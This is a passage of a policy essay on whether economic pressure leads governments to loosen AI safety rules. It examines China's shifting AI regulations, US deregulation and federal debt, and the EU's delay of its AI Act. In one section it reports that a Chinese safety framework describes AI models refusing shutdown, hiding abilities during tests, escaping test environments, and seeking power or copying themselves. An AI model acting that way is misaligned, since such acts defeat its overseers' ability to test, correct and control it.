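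Much of that improvement may have existed only in the reported figures. Fisman and Wang divided each province's reported deaths by its limit, so a ratio above 1 meant the province had exceeded it. Many provinces ended the year just below 1 and very few just above it. If officials had only made roads and workplaces safer, the two groups should have been about the same size. For total deaths, a difference this large would almost never occur by chance.

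The break appeared in the year-end totals, but most categories showed nothing unusual after nine months. Coal mining was the main exception. The break was smallest for fires and for workplace accidents that killed three or more people, both of which are harder to hide. A death counted as a road death only if it came within seven days of the crash, so officials close to their limit had a reason to keep badly injured people alive past the seventh day, and some reportedly did.

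International comparisons also cast doubt on China's official figures. The figures imply that in 2005 China's workplace death rate was almost the same as America's and its road death rate was about half America's, although China was much poorer.

Some of the improvement could still be real. Fisman and Wang had no independent count of deaths, and a province might have made its mines safer and then adjusted the figures slightly to get under the limit. Some provinces also barred local officials from promotion if their cities exceeded a limit. Those provinces became about 10 percentage points less likely to exceed their limits, compared with an earlier failure rate of 19 percent. Either better safety or better cooperation in hiding deaths could explain the drop.

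Provinces that met their economic growth targets also tended to meet their safety limits. Officials may have achieved both, but those who manipulate one set of figures may well manipulate the other. A researcher who relied on official statistics could therefore wrongly conclude that a government under economic pressure had maintained its safety standards. The same problem could arise in AI policy if a government rewards officials for a low number of reported AI incidents.

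### From companies to governments

The findings about airlines and workplaces apply most directly to AI developers. A developer that is running out of cash may cut its safety research or shorten its tests even if its managers take the danger seriously. But its finances may have little to do with the national economy, because investors can put money into AI during a slump or withdraw it during a boom. Even in aviation, the link between finances and safety appears in comparisons between airlines but not for the industry as a whole. The American industry did not have more accidents per flight in its low-profit years between 1955 and 1986.

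Workplace injuries are also common enough for a company to notice when its cuts have gone too far. An AI developer might cut its safety work for years without any visible harm and conclude that the work was unnecessary, much as the managers at Windscale did after their first successful run.

Governments differ from companies in how much safety they can afford. Testing frontier AI systems costs very little compared with the budget of a large state, and the United States and China could pay for it even in a severe recession. A small country might close its testing institute to save money. If Washington or Beijing drops a test, the reason is more likely to be a deadline, competition with a rival, or pressure from developers.

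## How China's AI rules have moved with its economy

China offers the closest thing to a direct test of whether a weak economy changes AI policy, because its growth and its AI rules have both swung sharply since 2017. In a July 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, Scott Singer and Matt Sheehan attribute the changes in the rules to how confident Chinese leaders are in the country's technology and how well the economy is doing. Leaders loosen the rules to let companies grow when they think China is behind, and tighten control when they feel strong, even if business suffers.

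If this is right, economic trouble makes Beijing more permissive. But looser censorship does not by itself raise the risk of an accident or a loss of control, so it matters which rules Beijing relaxed.

### Four periods since 2017

The names and dates of the periods are Singer and Sheehan's. The growth figures for 2025 and 2026 are more recent.

| Period | Confidence in Chinese AI | Economic growth | AI rules |
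|---|---|---|---|
| "Go-Go Era", 2017 to early 2020 | Behind and catching up | About 6.5% a year | Very few |
| "Crackdown Era", 2020 to late 2022 | High | 2.3% in 2020, 8.4% in 2021 | Strict rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes |
| "Catch-Up Era", late 2022 to early 2025 | Shaken by ChatGPT | 3.1% in 2022, 5.4% in 2023 | Softened rules on generative AI, general AI law delayed |
| "Crossroads Era", since early 2025 | High again after DeepSeek | 5.0% in 2025, 4.6% in the first nine months of 2026 | Labels on AI content, then several other measures |

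In 2017 China's government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Cities competed to offer subsidies, and China's share of global investment in AI startups rose from 11 percent in 2016 to 48 percent in 2017. Leaders saw little need for rules while China was catching up, and most of the AI they knew did narrow tasks such as recognizing faces or speech.

By 2020 Chinese companies dominated the world market for facial recognition, and many in the Communist Party believed the country had caught up with the United States. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, took the lead in AI policy. The government halted the stock market launch of the payments company Ant Group and fined the online retailer Alibaba $2.8 billion. One new regulation required platforms to promote "positive energy" in their recommendations, and another required labels on deepfakes. Singer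 and Sheehan argue that the strong growth of 2021 convinced leaders that the economy could withstand these measures.

Annual growth doesn't fit the periods as neatly as their account suggests. Growth in 2021 was high partly because 2020 had been so bad. From 2020 through 2022 the economy grew by an average of about 4.6 percent a year, less than in 2023, when the rules became softer, and the same as in the first nine months of 2026. Brands and Beckley even say Beijing cracked down on technology companies while the economy was slowing. The evidence that the economy was weaker in the third period than in the second comes mainly from jobs, property and local government debt.

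### The generative AI rules of 2023

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Chinese leaders discovered that American companies were well ahead. New American limits on chip exports seemed to threaten China's chances of catching up. The same winter, people in several cities protested against pandemic lockdowns. Youth unemployment reached 21.3 percent in June 2023, and the government then temporarily stopped publishing the figure. Property investment fell 10 percent, and many local governments could not pay salaries.

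The CAC nevertheless published a strict draft regulation on generative AI in April 2023. It required developers to guarantee the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of their training data, which Singer and Sheehan call effectively impossible. Chinese scholars held roundtables and published proposals for softer wording. The search company Baidu had opened its chatbot to invited users in March, and it and other large companies quietly lobbied for similar changes. The final version, published in July, adopted many of the suggestions.

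| Subject | April draft | July text |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Developers must guarantee that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Developers must take effective measures to improve these qualities |
| Banned output | Retrain the model within three months so that it doesn't repeat the output | Correct the model, with no fixed deadline |
| Users' identity | Users must give their real names | No such clause |
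| Security assessment | Before any public launch | Only for services that could sway public opinion or mobilize people |
| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan where no other law applies | No amounts |
| Private research | No clear exemption | Exempt if the public in mainland China can't use the system |

None of the changes removed a protection against physical or catastrophic danger. Neither version required developers to test whether a model could help someone make a weapon or might escape their control. The changes concerned accuracy, control over users and the burden on companies. Several, especially the removal of the three-month deadline, made the censorship rules easier to comply with, but both versions required AI content to reflect "core socialist values" and banned calls to overthrow the state. The narrower security assessment also shows what worried the regulators, since it depends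 on a service's influence over the public rather than on what the underlying model can do.

The exemption for private research matters most for frontier AI, because it lets a company train and study a powerful system outside the regulation as long as the public can't use it. A government that feared losing control of such systems would probably have wanted to see them before release. But in 2023, Chinese discussion of AI safety was only beginning to move beyond content control, so the exemption is poor evidence that the government knowingly took a risk.

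The economy was already in trouble when the CAC wrote the strict draft, so economic weakness did not soften the rules by itself. In *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, Sheehan writes that top leaders' priorities began to shift from control to catching up after ChatGPT, and that the CAC quickly recognized the change. The leadership also gave a larger role to the National Development and Reform Commission, the state's economic planner. The commission was the second of seven agencies to sign the July text, after the CAC, and signature order is one measure of influence in the Chinese bureaucracy.

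Chinese leaders took fairly little risk when they relaxed censorship of chatbots, even if they hoped the growth would win back support after the protests of late 2022 gave them a reason to feel insecure. Singer and Sheehan point out that a chatbot answers one person at a time, so a forbidden answer about Taiwan threatens the party much less than a social media post that millions of people share.

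### Why 2025 makes a better test

From 2020 to early 2025, confidence in technology and the condition of the economy rose and fell together, at least in Singer and Sheehan's account. Some simple algebra shows why this makes it impossible to tell which of them changed the rules. Let T be +1 when leaders are confident in Chinese AI and −1 when they are not, and let E be +1 when they think the economy is strong and −1 when they think it is weak. Suppose that the strictness of the rules is

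S = aT + bE

where a and b are how much each cause matters. In the Crackdown Era T and E were both +1, so strictness was a + b. In the Catch-Up Era both were −1, so it was −(a + b). Strict rules followed by loose ones tell us that a + b is positive, but they would look the same if the economy did all the work or none of it.

In early 2025 DeepSeek, a little-known Chinese company, released a model called R1 that performed about as well as the leading American ones. Leaders' confidence returned while the economy stayed weak, so T became +1 and E stayed at −1. Strictness is then a − b, so tighter rules would mean that confidence matters more than the economy, and looser rules would mean the opposite.

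Singer and Sheehan describe this as the first time since 2017 that the two causes had moved in opposite directions. But the causes were also mismatched in their first period, when growth was steady and leaders thought China was behind. The rules were loose then, which again suggests that confidence matters more than growth, but this is weak evidence because few people were using AI products that a regulator could have restricted.

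### The economy since DeepSeek

The mismatch has continued. China's economy grew by 5.0 percent in the first quarter, 4.3 percent in the second and 4.5 percent in the third, according to official figures that Li (2026) reported in the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. Over the nine months, retail sales rose by only 2.6 percent, and investment in fixed assets such as factories and buildings fell by 7.2 percent. Investment in property development fell by 20.6 percent, according to EconoTimes' *China's GDP Grows 4.6% Through September as Investment Falls* (2026).

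Technology is the main exception. China Briefing, a business news service, credited third-quarter growth to a technology-driven export boom. At a July briefing, the state planner said that AI-related industries were growing by more than 30 percent and that China had 2.8 times as much AI computing power as a year earlier, according to 信報 (2026), a Hong Kong business newspaper. IT之家 (2026), a Chinese technology site, reported that the planner's spokesperson also praised new models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot.

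The economy may therefore be less weak than the E of −1 implies. Prices were also rising again, by about 1 percent overall, according to China Daily's *Ensuring transition from old to new growth drivers* (2026). When AI provides much of a country's growth, confidence in technology is hard to separate from confidence in the economy. But households still faced a property slump and a shortage of good jobs, and a government in this position has an obvious motive to protect its most successful industry from burdensome rules.

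### What the government did with its rules

| Date | Measure | Main purpose | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | AI Plus plan | Spread AI through the economy | Policy plan |
| September 2025 | Labels on AI-generated content | Prevent deception | Binding |
| September 2025 | Safety framework, version 2.0 | Guard against many risks, including loss of control | Guidance |
| 2025 | Revised Cybersecurity Law | Commit the state to AI safety in general terms | Law, but with no new duties for developers |
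| March 2026 | 15th Five-Year Plan | Guide officials until 2030 | Policy plan |
| 2026 | Rules on AI companions | Prevent dependence and protect children | Binding |
| May 2026 | Guidelines on AI agents | Detect and stop improper behavior | Guidelines |
| September 2026 | Safety framework, version 3.0 | Add risks from agents and self-improving AI | Guidance |

The labelling rules require a visible notice on AI-generated content and a hidden tag in the file. China Briefing reported in October 2026 that officials had stepped up enforcement, and *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) names the video editor Jianying among the apps they punished. Sheehan traces the labelling requirement to a regulation from autumn 2021, which officials hardly enforced and then made more precise over the next four years, so the recent enforcement may not be a return to control, although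 it looks like one. Officials continued this work through the Catch-Up Era despite a weak economy and low confidence.

The rules on AI companions, chatbots that act as friends or partners, changed much as the 2023 rules did. The final version softened several requirements but strengthened child protection, for example by banning virtual partners for minors, according to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, an issue of the AI Safety in China newsletter from the Beijing organization Concordia AI. A University of Cologne blog explains that providers must also pass a security assessment when they launch, make major technical changes or reach a million registered users. Chinese regulators may often publish a strict draft and relax it after companies object. If so, the softening in 2023 is weaker evidence of the economy's influence than it first appears, although Singer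 and Sheehan call the pushback that year unprecedented.

AI Plus pushed policy in the opposite direction. When Singer and Sheehan wrote, it was mainly a slogan for using AI in ordinary industries, and local governments were already making up targets to match it. Liaoning province promised an AI industry worth 100 billion yuan by 2027. A formal plan followed in August 2025, and the Five-Year Plan repeated much of it. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a Stanford University project's collection of expert comments on the Five-Year Plan, the economist Martin Chorzempa counts 52 mentions of AI in the new plan, up from six in the previous one. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, also writing there, highlights the plan's call for "trigger-based regulation," in which officials let a technology develop and step in when a concrete risk appears. That approach suits problems that start small, but it could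 be too slow for an AI system that causes serious harm the first time it fails.

The Five-Year Plan also covers AI safety in more detail than any earlier plan. It calls for managing risk throughout an AI system's life, with monitoring, early warnings and emergency responses. But the only specific dangers it lists are data abuse, deepfakes and privacy breaches, according to AI Safety in China's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026). It doesn't specifically mention AI-assisted weapons or loss of control over AI, although it calls for "exploring pathways" toward artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most mental work.

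In March 2026 a general AI law still did not look imminent, but by the end of July the state planner was promising to speed up the legislation. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), which summarizes press reports from November, reports that officials planned safety standards for every stage from development to use, but the government had set no date and published no text.

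### Tighter rules, but mostly for ordinary harms

On balance, China's rules tightened after DeepSeek. The government added binding requirements on AI labelling and AI companions, punished violators and, in October 2026, introduced export controls on AI. The newsletter AI Safety in China argued that the controls would not end the release of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Officials in DeepSeek's home province reportedly began screening the company's investors, and some of its staff handed in their passports. The government dropped no major safety rule to help growth. In the equation, a appears to be larger than b.

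The result is less decisive than the algebra suggests. Between 2023 and 2026, AI moved from chatbots that answer questions to agents that act on their own, and any government might have written new rules in response. Economic weakness could also explain why so many of the safety measures are guidance rather than law. The four periods also differed from one another in many ways, which makes it easier to come up with a convincing explanation for any of them than to test it.

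The cycle of tightening and loosening explains very little about China's official concern over the most serious AI dangers. In July 2023, the month the CAC published its softened rules, China's ambassador to the United Nations warned the Security Council about AI risks "beyond human control," according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of Chinese statements compiled by the American research group MIRI. A Chinese safety framework explicitly described a loss-of-control scenario in September 2024. Both warnings came during the Catch-Up Era, while the economy was weak and before DeepSeek restored leaders' confidence. The warnings became more detailed in 2025 and 2026. Official concern about catastrophe seems to have grown with the technology, regardless of the economy.

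Guidance may still leave the public less protected than before if the danger from new models grows faster than developers' legal duties. None of the measures in the table requires a company to test a frontier model for dangerous abilities before training or releasing it. The government has also regulated ethics reviews of AI, but these need not include a test of the model's abilities.

### The fear of lost jobs

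Economic trouble can also turn a government against AI, because people who already struggle to find work have more to fear from automation. Sheehan asked roughly a dozen people who advise on Chinese AI policy to rank seven risks. Job losses rose from sixth in early 2024 to second in early 2026, almost level with misinformation. Sheehan calls these surveys very unscientific, but official documents changed in the same direction. The 2024 safety framework mentioned only that AI was changing "traditional views on employment," while the 2025 version warned of a significant decline in demand for traditional labor.

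Several of Sheehan's contacts said that a dispute over driverless taxis in Wuhan had changed officials' minds. In June 2024 a local taxi company accused technology companies of "snatching the rice bowls" of drivers. A Baidu taxi then hit a pedestrian, who was not badly hurt, and the dispute became one of the most popular topics on Chinese social media. One person told Sheehan that drivers had also paralyzed the service by ordering cars and canceling them, but Sheehan could find no record of this.

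The government has responded by trying to slow layoffs without slowing AI. The AI Plus plan calls for assessments of the risk to jobs, and a national standard now explains how to do them, but the assessments are voluntary. In a case that Beijing's labor bureau publicized, an arbitrator ruled that a company can't dismiss someone just because AI can do the job. In June 2026, the official trade union newspaper warned that 70 million jobs could be at risk and urged regulators to protect workers (Stanciuc 2026, *China's Workers' Daily calls for AI labour protections*). More generous unemployment benefits seem unlikely while Xi Jinping, China's leader, continues to warn against "welfarism."

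These worries partly fit Acemoglu and Robinson's theory that rulers resist technology when it threatens their hold on power. Chinese officials fear the unrest that unemployment from AI could cause, but they also need the growth it could bring, and so far they have tried to manage the technology rather than block it. The weak job market increases both pressures. A further slowdown could therefore make Beijing promote AI more eagerly, restrict its use in the workplace more tightly, or both.

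Protecting jobs would not make frontier systems much safer. A ban on replacing taxi drivers leaves developers free to train a more capable model, and a model that could help someone design a virus might put hardly anyone out of work. If companies expected to sell less AI at home, they might invest less in new models, but they could also sell more abroad.

### Is Beijing's concern about catastrophe real?

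Warnings about loss of control have come from high in the Chinese system. The 2024 framework included the warning that future AI might gather resources, copy itself and seek power, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). The 2025 version added that AI could suddenly become much more intelligent. In April 2025 the Politburo, the party's top decision-making group, held its first meeting devoted to AI since 2018, where Xi spoke of unprecedented risks. In July 2026 Xi told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control."

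MIRI, which wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, collected this and similar statements to show that China would cooperate. Some of the statements are substantive, such as Xi's agreement with President Joe Biden in November 2024 that AI should not control nuclear weapons.

The technical documents are more persuasive than the speeches because they are too detailed to work as propaganda. The *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), which China's cybersecurity standards committee (TC260) wrote under the CAC's guidance, describes models that refused to shut down, hid their abilities during tests or broke out of a test environment into real systems. It also warns that AI has begun to improve itself, perhaps faster than people can predict or control. Version 2.0 had already listed more than 30 practical measures, such as being able to restore an earlier version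 of a model, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*.

The same framework, which is voluntary for companies, states that promoting innovation is the first priority. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar in Beijing, said in an interview republished by 华侨网 (2026), a Chinese-language news site, that regulators can still judge companies against it. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) similarly thought version 2.0 might preview later standards and perhaps regulations. The labelling rules support this view, since a requirement that officials barely enforced in 2021 became a firm one four years later, although that is a long time in AI.

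Sceptics point first to enforcement, noting that Chinese authorities still concentrate on politically sensitive content. The leading Chinese developers generally treat safety as complying with rules, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of the Shanghai conference that also describes the authorities' focus. The newsletter AI Safety in China reports that a major state-affiliated think tank accepts that very advanced AI might escape control but gives the problem medium-to-low priority because it seems unlikely to happen soon. The word "control" is also ambiguous in Chinese policy, where it can mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Experts in DigiChina's *Forum* on Xi's speech doubted that leaders were worried about AI systems pursuing goals of their own.

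The behavior of Chinese companies is mixed too. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that some American developers slowed their releases in 2026 because of security risks, while Chinese developers kept releasing open-weight models that are good at hacking. Yet Z.ai, which developed the model in that story, released it in stages, and AI Safety in China reported in October that Moonshot had restricted its Kimi model's use for cyberattacks. These precautions are stronger evidence of caution than a speech because a company can lose customers by taking them.

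The most likely explanation is that some officials and scientists take the danger seriously and have persuaded the leadership to prepare for it, but not to accept slower growth. That would explain why such detailed documents impose such light duties. Nobody can yet tell whether Beijing would drop precautions against catastrophe under economic pressure, because it has required so few of them. That could change if the AI law includes binding tests for frontier models and the economy is still weak when companies ask the government to relax them.

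## AI policy in the United States, Europe, Japan and Russia

The United States was removing AI rules in January 2025, when its companies had the most capable AI systems and its economy had just grown by 2.8 percent in a year, more than twice as fast as the EU's. China, by contrast, was adding AI rules during a property slump. If a weak economy made governments accept more danger from AI, Europe should have loosened its rules earlier and further than the United States.

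Economic weakness can explain a change in the rules only if it came before the change. The explanation is more convincing if officials mention the weakness. They don't always give their real reasons, but a minister who cites slow growth when dropping a rule at least sees a connection between the two.

### The American turn of 2025

In October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered developers to tell the government when they trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. This was the main federal requirement for frontier systems. Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, the first day of his second term.

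A change of party explains the timing of the decision to drop this precaution better than either the economy or the AI race does. The economy was growing well and Trump had just won an election, so the decision doesn't look like a risk taken by a government in trouble. The officials who dropped the precaution had also never believed in it. Republicans had promised in their July 2024 platform to repeal Biden's order, arguing that it held back innovation. The American lead hadn't visibly shrunk either, since DeepSeek released R1 on the day Trump revoked the order and American markets took another week to react.

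Officials still cited the AI race to justify the new policy. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, opens with Trump's statement that the country must "achieve and maintain unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance." Andrews, in *White House unveils AI Action Plan*, describes the plan's heavy focus on removing barriers to innovation in the face of competition from China.

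The plan still included some safety work. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, a summary in a database of AI laws and policies, lists research on how models work internally, evaluations, national security assessments and protections against biological weapons among the plan's priorities. The administration also kept the federal body that tests frontier models, but gave it a new name without the word "safety". However, the government no longer required companies to report the dangers they found.

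On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), created a task force to challenge those laws in court. It gave the Commerce Department 90 days to list the state laws it considered onerous, and states with listed laws could lose some federal broadband money. Trump's advisers were to draft a federal law that would override conflicting state laws.

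The order gives several reasons: the United States is "in a race with adversaries for supremacy," 50 different sets of rules are hard for start-ups to follow, and some states force companies to build ideological bias into their models. It does not cite debt or weak growth. It mentions the economy only as a success, crediting earlier deregulation with trillions of dollars of investment.

Much of this has little to do with the dangers of frontier AI. The only state law the order names is Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination. But in September 2025 California passed a law that requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. The order exempts child safety, most rules on data centers and states' own use of AI from the federal law it proposes. It does not exempt rules on catastrophic risk, so the federal law could remove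 state duties without replacing them.

### An economy that leans on AI

Economic motives may have mattered even though the orders don't mention them. Smith (2025), in *Trump is betting his presidency on AI. Can he sell it?*, asked why a president who had barely discussed AI during the campaign embraced it so quickly. An official replied that Trump's interest grew when he saw the investment figures. A large carmaker might promise to invest $5 billion or $10 billion, whereas the chief executive of OpenAI announced a $500 billion project beside Trump the day after the inauguration. By December, many in the administration believed that AI was producing nearly all the growth in an otherwise stagnant economy.

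The belief that AI was holding up the American economy was probably exaggerated. Jason Furman, a former White House economist, estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* in November 2026 that building data centers had so far raised American GDP by only about 0.3 percent, because most of the money pays for imports. Adding the effect of the stock market boom brings the gain to about 0.6 percent. But an administration that thinks one industry is holding up the economy has a strong reason not to burden it, even if it overestimates the industry's contribution.

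This is the best evidence for an economic motive in Washington, but it concerns a boom rather than a decline. A government can depend on an industry because the industry is doing well. Washington's dependence on the AI industry grew mostly after Trump had revoked Biden's order, so it better explains why the rules stayed loose than why they were loosened.

### Growing out of a $40 trillion debt

The American national debt passed $40 trillion in August 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC, "We can grow our way out of that" (Lichtenberg, 2026). At a meeting of G20 finance ministers later that month, he called growth the only way out and urged other countries to deregulate, according to Axios' *Scott Bessent's message to the G20* (2026). He did not mention AI in these remarks, but Pringle's *Trump plans to grow his way out of $40 trillion debt crisis* (2026) reports that confidence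 in American growth comes mainly from the AI boom. The Washington Examiner's *Can AI avert the impending federal budget crisis?* (2026) finds that higher productivity from AI seems to be a significant part of the administration's forecast of 3 percent growth.

A short calculation shows how much growth the plan needs. What matters is the debt's size relative to the economy, which changes each year by roughly

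primary deficit + debt × (real interest rate − real growth rate)

The primary deficit is the gap between spending and revenue before interest payments. The Council on Foreign Relations podcast *Can AI Help the U.S. 'Grow' Its Way Out of Debt?* puts it at about 2.6 percent of GDP, with a real interest rate of 1.4 percent, growth of about 2 percent and debt held by the public at about 100 percent of GDP. (The $40 trillion, about 122 percent of GDP, also includes money that parts of the government owe to each other.) Debt held by the public therefore rises by about 2.6 + 1.4 − 2 = 2 percentage points of GDP a year. To hold it steady by growth alone, the economy would have to grow by about 4 percent a year, twice the present rate.

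At 3 percent growth, the debt would still rise by about 1 percentage point of GDP a year unless Congress cut the primary deficit by 1 percent of GDP, or roughly $330 billion a year. Bessent added spending restraint to the plan in September (Financial News, *Bessent*, 2026). The economy actually grew at an annualized rate of only 1.5 percent in the second quarter of 2026 (Financial News, 2026).

The calculation leaves out the extra tax revenue that growth brings. Economists at Yale's Budget Lab and a team from the Brookings Institution and the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis have estimated AI's effect on the whole budget.

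| Estimate | Scenario | Result | Without the AI boom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yale, May 2026 | Productivity grows 2.5% a year and workers find new jobs | Debt at 100% of GDP in 2035 | 118% |
| Yale, May 2026 | Same, but many stop working and receive about $5,500 a year each | Debt at 108% | 118% |
| Yale, May 2026 | Same, but they receive about $42,000 a year each | Debt at 112% | 118% |
| Yale, July 2026 | The economy grows 3.3% a year and workers' share of income falls | $216 billion more revenue in 2030 | Deficit of $2.2 trillion in 2030 |
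| Brookings and Minneapolis Fed, July 2026 | A once-in-a-generation rise in productivity | Deficit falls to about 2% of GDP by 2036 | About 6% |

The May figures come from Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026). Even in the best of these scenarios, the debt only levels off. Martha Gimbel, the Budget Lab's director, said in *AI could solve America's $39 trillion debt crisis* (Angelo, 2026), "It seems unlikely that AI will be some kind of free, infinite money tree."

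The US tax system limits how much revenue the federal government would gain from AI. The top federal rate is 37 percent on wages but 23.8 percent on long-term investment gains, and companies pay 21 percent on profits. If AI moves income from workers to the owners of software and machines, the government collects less from each dollar. *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (Axios, 2026) points out that the extra revenue in Yale's July estimate would cover only about a tenth of the deficit.

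Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash (2026), in *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*, warn that more than half of the improvement in the last row of the table could disappear. Besides the tax problem, longer lives would raise the cost of pensions and health care, displaced workers would need support, and interest rates would probably rise. The fifth cost is an AI arms race, which could add more than $350 billion to defense spending over a decade, according to Bove (2026), in *AI’s $2.2 trillion deficit fix is already half fake, economists say*. A government that joins the race to repair its budget could therefore spend part of the gain on racing.

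Kent Smetters, who runs a budget model at the University of Pennsylvania, told Pringle that the plan is "pretty clearly" not feasible. Initial Social Security benefits rise with productivity as well as prices, so the government owes pensioners more in a richer economy. World Commerce Review's *How the rise of AI matters for fiscal policy* objects that much of the projected improvement depends on Congress restraining spending in a way it has not done before.

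### Gambling for redemption

A government that keeps borrowing in the hope of a boom is taking a financial risk. *Gambling for Redemption and Self-Fulfilling Debt Crises* (Conesa and Kehoe, 2015) explains when this can make sense. Conesa and Kehoe wanted to understand why Greece, Ireland, Italy, Portugal and Spain kept borrowing after 2008, even as investors demanded higher interest rates.

In the model, a severe recession cuts output by 10 percent, and each year there is some chance of a full recovery. Tax revenue falls from 40 percent of pre-recession GDP to 36 percent, and the government must spend at least 30 percent. Because the government has less money during the recession, an extra dollar of public spending does more good then than after a recovery, which is a reason to borrow now and repay later.

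Borrowing too much exposes the government to panic. If investors expect a default, they refuse to buy new bonds, the government cannot repay the old ones, and the default they feared takes place. Above a certain level of debt, this happens with probability π each year. Let p be the chance of recovery and β the price today of a safe promise to pay 1 next year. A government whose debt is dangerous in a recession but safe after a recovery can sell the same promise for

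β × [p + (1 − p)(1 − π)]

If p is 20 percent and π is 5 percent, investors pay 4 percent less than for a safe bond. The discount rises to 5 percent once the debt is so large that even a recovery would not make it safe. A government near one of these thresholds may cut its debt to avoid the higher interest, while a government far above the threshold may decide that caution is no longer worth the hardship.

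The table shows what a government does in Conesa and Kehoe's main example. Debt is shown as a percentage of GDP before the recession, and the limits are approximate.

| Debt | In normal times | In a severe recession |
|---|---|---|
| Below 35 | Holds it steady | Borrows up to 35 |
| 35 to 60 | Holds it steady | Cuts it if close to 35, otherwise borrows up to 60 |
| 60 to 91 | Cuts it step by step | Cuts it if close to 60, but above about 70 borrows up to 91 |
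| 91 to 104 | Cuts it step by step | Defaults |
| Above 104 | Defaults | Defaults |

Even a selfless government can have reason to gamble during a bad enough slump. The government that gambles in Conesa and Kehoe's model has no office to lose and is trying to do its best for citizens, whereas the insecure leader in Goemans and Fey's model risks the country's welfare to stay in office.

The United States in 2026 does not fit the model well. Its economy was growing, and in the model a government with debt near 100 percent of GDP cuts that debt in normal times. The model's exact debt limits shouldn't be taken literally for a country whose bonds investors everywhere treat as safe. If defaulting is twice as costly as in the main example, the upper limit in normal times rises from 104 to 149 percent of GDP, but this does not change what the government should do when growth is normal and panic is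 possible.

Another explanation is that officials believe their own forecasts. Conesa and Kehoe contrast their theory with that of Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff, who argue that governments and lenders convince themselves that "this time is different." The White House's Council of Economic Advisers forecasts two years of 4 percent growth, and the host of the CFR podcast found no higher forecast. If Bessent shares that optimism, Washington is misjudging growth rather than making a desperate bet. A third possibility is that politicians find it easier to promise growth than tax increases.

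Borrowing in the hope of an AI boom could make AI more dangerous only indirectly, by giving the government a reason to avoid safety rules that would delay the revenue. But the delay would cost little. If a rule held back the whole boom in Yale's July scenario by three months, the Treasury would lose at most about a quarter of the $216 billion in 2030, or $54 billion, which is 2.5 percent of the deficit. Holding back only the newest models for three months would cost much less. A government that depends on AI revenue also has a reason to prevent accidents, because a disaster that turned the public against AI could end the boom.

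### Slower growth and calls for stricter rules in 2026

In 2026, US growth slowed and the debt passed $40 trillion, but much of the pressure in Washington was for stricter AI rules, the opposite of what we would expect if economic trouble loosened them. By October, a major AI safety bill was before Congress, and Anthropic was circulating its own draft, which safety advocates considered weaker. According to The Next Web, the draft would let the government block a model only if it could show a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Even this limited power to block models would go beyond anything in Biden's executive order.

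The Federal Trade Commission also used its existing powers to open a consumer-protection investigation of Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News reported that the commission had subpoenaed both companies for documents about safety incidents and safeguards. The investigation and the bill show that officials and lawmakers can become more demanding while the economy is slowing, although neither is a new safety standard.

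Public opinion is one likely reason. In an AP-NORC poll that October, 64 percent of American adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and 8 percent said too slowly. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 73 percent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. These answers don't show how voters would weigh safety against jobs or a Chinese lead. But an unpopular president who relaxed AI rules to win voters over would be offering something most of them don't want.

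Congress also seems to treat the debt and AI safety as separate subjects. Douglas Elmendorf, a former director of the Congressional Budget Office, told The Center Square that there was no sign of Congress considering AI's effect on taxes and spending, even as it debated AI safety. Elmendorf had just modeled that effect in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026). If lawmakers are not thinking about AI as a way to reduce the debt, the debt is unlikely to be deciding their votes on AI safety.

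### Europe delays its AI Act

The European Union is the clearest case of economic worry leading to looser AI rules. Its main AI law, the AI Act, entered into force in August 2024. A month later Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, published a report for the European Commission on why Europe was falling behind. He argued that slow productivity growth threatened Europe's ability to pay for its welfare states and defense, and called for at least €750 billion a year in extra investment. He also criticized the EU's digital rules, including the AI Act, as a burden on innovative companies.

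Pressure to delay the law grew over the next year. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause on the rules for high-risk uses of AI and those for general-purpose models. The Commission refused. That September, Draghi proposed pausing only the high-risk rules. Two months later the Commission proposed delaying those rules in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI.

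Parliament approved the package on June 16, 2026, and the Council, which represents the member governments, approved it on June 29. It took effect on July 27, six days before the main high-risk duties would have begun.

| Rule | Original start | After the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models, including the most capable | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | Unchanged |
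| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, lending and policing | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk systems in products such as medical devices | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| Hidden marks in content from AI systems already on sale | August 2026 | December 2026 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or of child abuse | None | December 2026 |

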